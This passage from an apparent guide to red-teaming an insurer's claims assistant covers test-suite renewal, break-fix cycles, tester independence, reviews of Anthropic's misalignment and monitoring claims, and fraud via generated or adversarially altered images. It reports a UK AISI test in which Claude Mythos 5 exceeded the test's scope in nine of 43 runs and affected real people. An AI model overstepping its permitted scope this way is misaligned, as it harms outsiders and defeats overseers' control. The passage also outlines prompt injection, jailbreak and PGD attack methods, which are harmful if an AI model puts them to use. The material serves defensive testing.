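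If Tarn stores the assistant's replies as well as the scores, it can rescore the old replies when it adopts a new judge and see how many verdicts change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If half of the replies a judge flags are false alarms, and the errors are independent, four flagged replies have a 94% chance of including at least one real success. Tarn avoids most of these problems with the grey note because a rule can check the payment recommendation.

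### Keeping a suite fresh

One remedy for overfitting is to hide part of the suite from the people who write the fixes. Tarn could give its engineers half the variants of the grey note and leave the other half with a colleague who reports only whether they worked. This would expose the footer fix at once. The protection weakens with use, because each time the engineers learn that a fix has failed on the hidden half and try again, they find out a little about what is in it. Hidden variants of one attack also resemble the visible ones, so holding back a whole method, such as all the attacks that use photographs, is a harder and more informative test.

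Tarn can also ask a language model to write new variants. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) did this for a large set of harmful requests from 2024 and tested 14 models on the old and new English versions. On a scale where 1 means the model refused everything, scores fell by 0.06 on average. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the new requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1 on both versions, but only because their providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model.

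An average drop of 0.06 is modest compared with the gains from adaptive attacks described earlier. *SSP-Bench* also warns that generated tests can drift from their intended subject, and that tests pitched at today's models soon become too easy. For example, a program asked for new invoice frauds may produce a request for a fake passport. Tarn's assistant will refuse it, but the refusal doesn't show how the assistant handles invoice fraud.

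Renewing the tests regularly goes further by adding recently discovered attacks. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that collects many candidate attacks, selects an effective subset and can be rerun whenever new models or attack methods appear. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their collection every quarter through further contests, each with new scenarios.

Replacing attacks means that scores from different quarters no longer measure the same thing. If Tarn replaces half its attacks and the attack success rate rises from 2% to 5%, the assistant may have got worse or the attacks may have got better. Tarn can find out by running the new attacks against the previous version of the assistant, if the vendor still offers it. If Tarn also kept a fixed set of old attacks, it could compare scores on that set across quarters.

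### Break-fix cycles

Several developers now treat finding and fixing flaws as one continuous process. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), an early public account, describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used for its Phi-3 family of small language models. The developers assembled safety examples, trained the model on them, and ran a range of benchmarks to choose a promising version. A separate red team attacked that version. Its findings went into new training examples, and the cycle started again.

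The red team played both an unskilled user who simply asks for harmful content and a more capable attacker who uses encodings, published jailbreaks or gradual escalation over several messages. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft attributes this to the repeated rounds, which it says addressed many more risks than a single round of training usually can.

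The 75% probably overstates the protection against new attacks. The red team's findings had shaped the training data, so the test prompts were at least related to that data. The four-language tests of Phi-3.5 mentioned earlier support this suspicion. Phi-3.5-MoE resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play over several messages could still get it to produce violent content and fake news in all four languages.

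Fixes also have side effects. On a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe requests but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe requests and 12.4% of the safe ones. For Tarn, refusing a safe request might leave an honest driver's claim stuck. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix may introduce new risks. They suggest that attackers and defenders working together may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round of red teaming does.

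Google's current process follows a similar path from finding to stored test, on a much larger scale. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attacks come from human testers, automated searches, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, record the technique and the harm, and assign someone to deal with it. A program then generates variants, which the company divides into separate sets for training and checking its defences. To measure a defence, Google runs the attacks on products such as Gmail with and without it.

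For urgent cases, Google uses "point fixes", such as a rule that blocks a specific text pattern, because they take effect sooner than retraining. Tarn could block the exact wording of the grey note within an hour. But the stored test would then pass because of the block, even if the assistant was as vulnerable as before. Tarn could check whether the underlying fault remains by running the test with the block switched off, as Google does with its defences.

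OpenAI retrains its browser agent on newly found attacks. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model, and copies techniques it sees real attackers using. Neither company's account gives attack success rates before and after its fixes, so an outsider can't tell how much the cycle helps.

A developer's report that a model improved after a break-fix cycle is a poor guide to how well the model will resist new attackers. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Google DeepMind had trained Gemini against a continuing supply of newly found injections, and that Gemini 2.5 was more resilient as a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in Gray Swan's contest. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still be weaker than other models, and the contest left out the filters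 that protect Google's products.

### Which changes call for a new exercise?

Stored attacks cover the inputs, tools and goals that existed when somebody wrote them. The suite is usually enough for a change that leaves all of these the same, but it has no tests for anything new that the assistant can read or do.

A new version of the same vendor's model is an intermediate case. In Franco's study, the success rate of tree search on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, despite the overall rise described earlier. A suite containing only such requests would have wrongly suggested that the newer model was harder to attack overall, so it is worth running at least a short automated search for new attacks on each new version.

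| Change at Tarn | What to run |
|---|---|
| Engineers reword an instruction or fix an ordinary bug | The suite |
| The assistant gets more documents of the same kinds | The suite |
| The vendor releases a new version of the same model | The suite and a short automated search |
| Tarn moves to another vendor's model | The suite and a new red-team exercise |
| The assistant starts reading voice messages or video | A new exercise on those inputs, and the suite |
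| The assistant may pay small claims without a handler | A new exercise on payments, and the suite |
| Another insurer reports a new kind of attack | A short exercise on that attack, then new stored tests |

Automatic payment is the easiest of these changes to overlook. If Tarn lets the assistant pay claims under £500 by itself, the model and most of its instructions stay the same, and the suite may return the same scores as before. But a fraudster no longer has to get past a human handler for these claims, and can now gain by submitting several small claims instead of one large one. No stored test covers this tactic, because it offered no advantage before the change.

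## Who should do the red teaming, and how independent must they be?

Tarn's claims director wants the assistant to pay small claims by itself and expects this to save £400,000 a year. The new payment process now needs red teaming. If the director picks the testers, pays them from the project's budget and signs off their report, the test may be too gentle, even if nobody intends it. An outside consultant who hopes for another contract next year also has a reason to please the director.

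It is easier to check independence one part at a time.

| Part | What to ask | A weak answer at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who hires, promotes and can dismiss the testers? | The claims director |
| Budget | Who can cut the money, and when? | The project team, at any time |
| Scope | Who decides what the testers may attack? | The engineers, who leave out the payment tool |
| Access | What can the testers see and use? | A demonstration with made-up claims |
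| Publication | Who can change or stop the report? | The claims director approves the final text |
| Risk acceptance | Who may decide to live with a fault? | The engineer who would have to fix it |

Tarn can check most of these in an organisation chart, a contract and a written scope. Access is the exception, because the testers may never receive the password for the payment logs even if the contract grants them access.

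Risk acceptance gets the least attention. Suppose the triple payment for one dent costs Tarn £20,000 a year and a fix would cost £60,000. Accepting the fault for a year may be sensible, but a manager who will answer for the loss should make that decision, not the engineer or the tester. Tarn should record the manager's name, the expected loss and the date the decision expires. The £20,000 estimate is based on customers triggering the fault by accident, so it will be too low once a fraudster learns about it.

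### A team inside the company

Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, grew out of earlier red-teaming work at the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, an average of slightly under two operations a month. The team only identifies risks. Product teams have the resources to fix them, and partner teams run the safety benchmarks.

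This division removes the incentive testers would have to find fewer faults if they also had to write the fixes. Working on many products also helps, because a team that has seen hidden instructions work in one product can try them in the next and can see which faults keep coming back. The testers ask specialists about replies they can't judge, and they work with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define which kinds of content count as harmful.

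Microsoft's testers still work for the company that wants to sell the products. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain who finds risks and who fixes them, but not who can hold back a release. Outsiders also depend on what Microsoft chooses to tell them, in this case five case studies from more than 80 operations.

Tarn could copy the structure by having two testers report to its chief risk officer, but they wouldn't have the same breadth of experience, since two people who test the same three systems every year will start to share the engineers' assumptions.

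### Experts the developer hires

OpenAI has used outside testers since it prepared the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme. OpenAI first decides which subjects matter for a new model and recruits people with expertise in them. It then chooses which versions of the model they will see, writes their instructions and gives them a way to record what they find. Staff turn some findings into automated tests for later models.

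According to OpenAI's system card, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, red teamed GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. Ahmad and colleagues report that the testing found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. Testing only written replies would not have revealed this.

By the measures in the table, these testers are less independent than "external" implies. OpenAI selects them, pays them, sets their scope and decides what to do about their findings. When it invited people to join its red-teaming network in 2023, it warned that projects often involve non-disclosure agreements. The programme is worth having because it mainly provides knowledge that OpenAI's staff lack, but it gives the public much less assurance that somebody would have spoken up about a bad result.

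Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming is expensive, that its findings can go out of date when the model changes, and that testers may have to read disturbing material. They also note that early access can give some people or firms an advantage over their competitors. Tarn would face a similar problem with its screening rules if it hired a fraud consultant who also advises other insurers.

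### Governments and competitions

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its own test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

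The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did in such tests at the time, and has since changed that practice. Its report was therefore awkward for the institute as well as the developer. A government institute can publish such a report more easily because it doesn't need the developer's fees. In October, Anthropic followed with its own study of the nine runs, released alongside a separate report from the institute.

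The case is also a warning that red teaming can harm people who never agreed to take part. Sinha and colleagues want both sides to agree on rules in advance. For Tarn, those rules might require invented policyholders, payments only to an account that Tarn owns, and a named person who can stop the exercise at any hour.

Government institutes are unlikely to test a car insurer's claims assistant. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested the kind of general model that such an assistant runs on. Tarn can ask its vendor for similar results, but they won't cover Tarn's payment tool.

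An open competition brings in far more people than any institute employs. Few of the hundreds of people in Gray Swan's contest, described earlier, would have had careers that depended on the results. But contestants earned prizes only for attacks that worked, so they had no financial incentive to point out that a scenario was unrealistic or that the contest had left out an important harm. The organisers also withheld most of the successful attacks, so other people can't check them.

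Tarn could offer rewards for successful attacks on a copy of its system filled with invented claims. It would do better to pay for each new attack method than for each success, because otherwise it may pay for the same method many times.

### Researchers nobody invited

Some of the best-known findings about AI systems have come from people the developer didn't ask to test them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that a simple request could make ChatGPT output long passages of its training data, including personal contact details. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

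These researchers chose their own scope and needed only ordinary paid access. Several had a conflict of interest because they worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. But others could repeat the experiment, so readers had less need to trust the researchers.

Uninvited testers risk being sued or losing their accounts, because a developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies for these protections, because a company that picks its own critics may favour friendly ones.

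*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that passes each report to every developer it may concern. The same attack often works on several companies' models, so reporting it to only one developer leaves the others exposed. Sinha and colleagues would rather extend the existing system for reporting software flaws than build a separate one for AI. They expect AI flaws to need longer waiting periods before publication, because many have no known fix.

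Existing legal protection is patchy. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear how far the policy covers research into problems such as biased replies. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI research from the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as the platforms' terms.

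In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor" for its customers to adopt. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise not to take legal action over it. This is close to the first promise Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it binds only those companies. If Tarn adopted it, a researcher could test Tarn's assistant in good faith without risking legal action from Tarn, but might still break the terms of the company that hosts the language model.

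The real cases differ most in who controls the scope and the report.

| Case | Who sets the scope | Access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own team | Microsoft | Whole products before and after release | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's outside experts | OpenAI | Early versions of a model | Mostly OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | A model without its usual cyber safeguards | The institute, for its own report |
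| Gray Swan's contest | The organisers | Agents without the vendors' filters | The organisers |
| Training-data researchers | The researchers | Ordinary paid use | The researchers |

In all these cases, the developer decided whether to fix what the testers found. In finance, some rules give someone other than the developer a say in that decision.

### Two older models from finance

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties". The challengers need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence to get things changed.

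The guidance generally called for validation by people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result. These validators check whether the model's design makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Developers may do some of this work if an independent person reviews it critically. The regulators accepted that separate reporting lines help, but wanted banks to judge independence by what validators actually do. If a validator at Tarn reports to the board but has never delayed a release, their independence would look doubtful by that standard.

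Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied five similar principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. One of the principles is independent validation.

Much of this carries over to AI, including the authority to restrict a model's use until somebody fixes it. SR 11-7 also expected banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the internals secret, as is the case with Tarn's damage estimator. Comparing predictions with outcomes carries over less well. Unlike a borrower who loses their job, a fraudster is trying to deceive, and works to make a false estimate look right in the records. A validator who only compares estimates with paid invoices may therefore find a perfect match.

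The second model does assume an adversary. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks and other financial institutions with attacks that imitate those of real criminals. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires such threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years, for institutions that the authorities select. The central bank updated TIBER-EU in February 2025 to match DORA.

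A test under these rules runs roughly as follows. A small control team inside the institution knows about it, but the staff who defend the systems do not. The institution proposes which critical functions to include, and the authority must approve the scope. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the institution and how. The testers then attack the live systems for at least twelve weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so the remaining time isn't wasted.

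After the test, attackers and defenders review the attacks together. The institution sends the authority its findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses, and the authority certifies that the test met the requirements. Institutions may use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but must use external testers for at least every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers.

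Under these rules, the institution still pays for the testing, but it can't narrow the scope on its own or withhold the findings from its supervisor. It can usually withhold them from the public, because a published list of open weaknesses would help criminals.

An insurer could use the same sequence for an AI system, beginning with the intelligence report. Tarn would investigate what dishonest claimants and organised gangs are doing now before anyone writes an attack. The three-year cycle suits AI less well, since a vendor may replace the model several times between tests. These exercises also test only whether an intruder can get in, so Tarn would still need repeated runs to measure how often an attack works, and its regression suite between exercises.

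### What inside knowledge adds

Outsiders have fewer reasons to go easy on a system, but they usually know less about it, which can make their attacks less effective. For example, Nasr and colleagues' attacking program beat MELON more often once it had a full description of the defence.

Recent reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show the same tension in how to read evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support the view that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. A misaligned model is one that pursues something other than what its developers intended. One claim is that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is far from independent.

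Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They did no testing of their own and relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contains material the public version omits.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because its safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

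A reader of the public version could therefore have agreed with the conclusion but misunderstood what supported it. This matters for the next model, because people can no longer rely on limited capabilities for reassurance once those capabilities grow.

A second example concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure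 was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

But more access comes with limits on what reviewers can publish. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. It had engaged those reviewers before 15 October, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

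Anthropic has used its power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The other review was published in full even though it came with weaker publication rights, probably because METR's team had seen far more that was worth keeping secret.

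METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It could also state its main conclusions freely. Tarn could put the same disclosure clause in a red team's contract, so that the board would know when material had been removed, even if it couldn't read it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing can work well yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator who has read the private evidence offers a judgment that nobody else can check. Cotra would prefer companies to publish the evidence. Publishing a secret training method is a lot to ask. Publishing much of what Tarn's testers produce, such as the number of attempts, the judge's rules and the success rates, is easier because a fraudster couldn't learn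 from it how to write an invoice.

METR's independence is disputed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has about 35 employees, and by its own account some have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be very valuable. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

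In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team works in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment, which looks like at least some operational dependence.

Despite these ties, METR has criticised Anthropic in public, writing in a review of an earlier risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). METR's small staff is also less of a problem than Gyges suggests, because auditors of large companies check only samples of transactions, and Anthropic is also working with other evaluators. Gyges's last objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, is harder to answer. Publication rights would let METR tell the public if it lost access, but wouldn't restore that access.

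Tarn can get some of the benefits of both independence and inside knowledge by running an exercise in two stages. For the first week, outside testers see only what a customer sees. After that, Tarn gives them a handler's login, the assistant's instructions and access to an engineer who will answer questions. A customer might well find the failures that testers find in the first week. The second stage shows what a dishonest employee, or anyone that employee talks to, could do.

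### Who belongs on an insurer's team

Tarn needs people who can attack both the AI and the software around it, and may have to hire them from different places. A review cited by Sinha and colleagues covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security red teams. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms in advance, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. If Tarn hires only one kind of specialist, part of the claims assistant will probably go untested.

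Neither kind of red teamer is likely to know what a believable claim looks like. An experienced claims handler can explain which documents normally arrive together and which of the assistant's recommendations a busy colleague would approve without opening the file. Handlers also notice when a proposed fix would delay honest customers.

Fraud investigators know what dishonest claimants try in practice. They might predict that automatic payment below £500 will lead to many claims for £480, or that a gang will send one invoice to several insurers. They can also save the red team from spending a week on an attack that would cost a fraudster more than it earned.

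An actuary, who estimates insurance risks from data, can work out which findings matter most. Suppose the testers report two faults. One lets a skilled attacker steal £10,000, and Tarn expects ten such thefts a year. The other adds £40 to each of 50,000 repair estimates. The overpayments cost £2 million, far more than the £100,000 a year lost to theft, even though the theft sounds more alarming.

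For the damage estimator, the team also needs somebody who has repaired cars, because it can't tell whether the model was fooled without a reliable figure for the true cost. Where the assistant deals with injured or bereaved customers, Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or other relevant experts. The testers may need help too, since claims files contain photographs of fatal crashes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers step away from disturbing material and giving them mental-health support.

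Most of these specialists already work at Tarn, and some have their own conflicts of interest. The fraud investigators may have written the screening rules that the team will attack, and the handlers report to the claims director. Tarn could assign them to the red team for a few days each, have a leader from outside the claims department decide what goes into the report, and keep the director from writing the next appraisal of any handler who found a flaw in the project.

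## How are claims and damage-assessment models tested for manipulation?

A customer who wants a higher figure from Tarn's damage estimator can send false evidence, such as a photograph of somebody else's dent or a picture of a dent that never existed. They can also turn a genuine photograph into an adversarial example by changing its pixels. If a language model reads the claim, they can hide instructions to the model in a document or picture.

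Generated images and adversarial examples need separate tests because they cause different parts of the system to fail. Suppose a customer sends a generated picture of a smashed headlight and the estimator returns £600, the usual price of a new one. The estimator has worked correctly, but Tarn loses £600 because nobody checked whether the headlight was broken. With an adversarial example, the damage is real but the price is wrong. Tarn can tell the two faults apart by asking an experienced assessor to price the same photograph. If the assessor also arrives at £600, Tarn needs better checks on evidence, not a better estimator.

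| Manipulation | Known-pattern test | Question for a red team | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence | Resubmit photographs from old claims and fakes already on file | What is the cheapest false evidence that passes every check? | Insurers report it in real claims |
| Adversarial example | Replay altered photographs next to the originals | Can someone who sees only the final estimate push it up? | Experiments on medical images; only suggested for car claims |
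| Hidden instructions | Replay stored documents with and without the instruction | Which text that a claimant controls does the model read? | Experiments on AI agents |

### Reused and staged photographs

The simplest false evidence is a photograph from a claim the insurer has already paid. A program can catch an exact copy by comparing files, but this misses a cropped copy or a new photograph of the same dent.

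In *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence*, Li, Shen and Dong (2018) built a program for this harder case. They photographed 92 cars with minor damage in public car parks, taking four or five pictures of each. The program locates the damage, describes it and the whole car as lists of numbers, and searches past claims for the closest match. It ranked the right car first 19.6% of the time when it compared only whole cars, and 56.5% of the time (52 of the 92 cars) when it also compared the damaged areas.

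Every test photograph had a match in the database, so the experiment didn't measure how often the program would wrongly flag an honest customer's claim because the scratch resembles somebody else's. A real insurer also has far more than 92 cars on file. Image matching has improved since 2018, but Tarn still needs to test the program on repeat claims, which it should match, and on new claims for similar damage to a car of the same model and colour, which it shouldn't.

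Staged damage is harder to detect because the photograph and the dent are genuine and only the story is false. Tarn's known-pattern test could pair real photographs with stories that don't fit them, such as a scrape along the side with a report of a rear-end collision. A fraud investigator on the red team can look for false stories that are consistent with the damage.

### Can people or detectors spot a generated dent?

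The actuarial consultancy Milliman tested people with a quiz for *Accidents that never happened* (2025), its report on motor fraud. The report's summary, *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, gives their accuracy as 50% and says experienced professionals did no better than chance. But Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, told the Dutch Association of Insurers that the average was 46% on twenty pictures. Milliman sells advice to insurers, so an independent study is more useful.

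For *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, from two Canadian universities, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, including car damage, household damage and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators drew a new picture from each description. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures.

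Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. For car damage, they missed 27.8% of the fakes and rejected 38.0% of the real photographs. They did worst on genuine receipts, rejecting 51.3%, often because ordinary creases and crooked print looked suspicious.

Rejecting real photographs is a serious problem for an insurer, because most claims are honest. Suppose Tarn receives 10,000 photographs and 100 are fake. If reviewers made errors at the same rates as they did for car damage, they would catch 72 fakes and wrongly flag about 3,760 honest photographs, so only about one in 53 flagged photographs would be fake.

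The results also depended heavily on which generator produced the picture. The table shows the share of fakes that people and programs detected. The last column is for ViT-Det, the best of three specialised detectors.

| Image generator | People | Four general AI models, average | ViT-Det |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
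| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

People called 48.5% of the fake photographs fake, but only 35.8% of the real ones. Blind guessing would flag both equally often, so Tan and colleagues are slightly too harsh in describing the 48.5% as no better than chance. Still, an insurer couldn't rely on so small a difference.

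The general AI models made the opposite mistake and missed fakes. None of the four called any of the 200 real photographs fake. By the formula for clean runs, each model's false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 of Tarn's 9,900 honest photographs. A flag from one of these models is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of a flag is little evidence that a photograph is real. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave its confidence as five out of seven, and 29% of the time when it gave seven.

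Adding a person helps more than adding more models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes, but people's mistakes overlapped much less with the models'. Even so, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15.2% of the pictures.

Claims handlers might do better than these participants, who couldn't zoom in and had no claim file to compare with the picture. They might also do worse, because the participants knew some pictures were fake, while a handler may see hundreds of honest claims in a row. Several of the generators and models now have newer versions, so the exact rates are out of date.

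The fakes in this study were entirely new pictures. A fraudster may find it easier to photograph their own car and add a dent, since the number plate and driveway will already be right. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) used 30,000 real photographs, each with two edited versions, and the median edit covered about 4% of the picture. It found that detectors rely on traces spread across the whole image, so a detector that works on fully generated pictures may do worse on a genuine photograph with one added dent. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that detectors with reported accuracies above 95% became much less reliable in practical settings.

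People sometimes notice signs of editing that a program misses. Van der Laan describes a picture of a broken wing mirror in which the reflection shows that the mirror is intact. Van der Laan also warns that a driver could edit a photo of a badly damaged car to make it look new, buy full cover and claim for the damage later. A red team that tests only claims would miss this, because the driver uses the edited photo to buy the cover.

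An insurer can also control how photographs reach it. Van der Laan suggests asking for a video or having customers take photographs live in an app. Some image generators add hidden watermarks or signed records of where a picture came from, but Tan and colleagues point out that many don't and that people can remove the marks. Tarn should treat a watermark as evidence that a picture is fake, but never take a missing one as evidence that it is real.

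### What insurers have counted

Fraudsters already use AI-generated evidence in real claims, but the published figures don't show how often. Aviva, a large British insurer, detected a record £233 million of claims fraud in 2025 (Insurance Business, *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*), but that total includes fraud that didn't involve AI. The figures come from Aviva's own analysis (Aviva, 2026), and some of the more detailed ones exclude the Direct Line brands, which it bought in July 2025.

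Insurance Business reports a "growing number" of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, without giving a separate total for them. Insurance Times' *We work tirelessly to root out fraud* reports that the value of the motor fraud Aviva detected rose by 39%, but attributes this to more high-value attempts to inflate claims.

An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), attributes more than £230 million of fraudulent claims to AI tools. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its entries don't represent the OECD's official views.

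In *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, the US insurance-crime body NICB repeats an older figure, a 300% rise in doctored claim photographs at one large British insurer in a single year. Without the starting number, the rise could be from 10 to 40 or from 10,000 to 40,000. Any count of detected fakes also leaves out fakes nobody noticed, so it can rise because an insurer bought a better detector.

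Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 US consumers by the insurance-data company Verisk. In the survey, 15% thought it acceptable to exaggerate damage in a photograph, and 13% thought it acceptable to create a photograph of damage that never happened. The survey measured attitudes and doesn't show how many people have done either. The more useful finding for testers is that 52% thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast, because a detector that treats every edited photograph as fraud could accuse many people who only wanted a clearer picture.

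For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who worked for online merchants or shopping platforms. The interviewees described buyers using AI-made pictures of defects to get refunds without returning the goods. Some merchants asked for videos from several angles, but customers often refused, and checking a cheap item could cost more than the item was worth. An insurer that pays small claims from photographs alone would have a similar problem.

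### How an adversarial example works

To a model, a photograph x is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The model H turns the list into an answer. An attacker who wants the wrong answer t looks for an altered photograph x′ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to H(x′) = t

The bars denote the size of the change, such as the largest change to any single pixel. Attackers often instead set a maximum change, ε, and look for the most damaging alteration within that limit.

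Very small changes can work because an image has so many pixels. In a crude estimator, changing any pixel by one shade might move the price up or down by a tenth of a penny. Random one-shade changes to a million pixels would mostly cancel out and typically move the price by about £1. An attacker who knew which direction raised the price for each pixel could add £1,000. Real models are more complicated, but researchers generally think adversarial examples arise because parts of the models behave in roughly this additive way.

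### The mammogram experiment

Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, tested an image-manipulation attack with health insurance in mind. In their scenario, a claimant with a benign tumour alters a mammogram so that the insurer's model classifies the tumour as malignant and the insurer pays more.

One study trained a neural network to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, using 116 abnormal mammograms from a public database, 64 benign and 52 malignant. The images were rotated to create more training examples. The network correctly classified 99% of the training images and 97% of the test images.

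The first attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. After each small step, it trims any change larger than ε. The model's accuracy fell as the researchers allowed larger changes:

| Largest change allowed (ε) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.7% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% |
| 0.005 | 69.1% |
| 0.010 | 51.2% |
| 0.015 | 43.1% |

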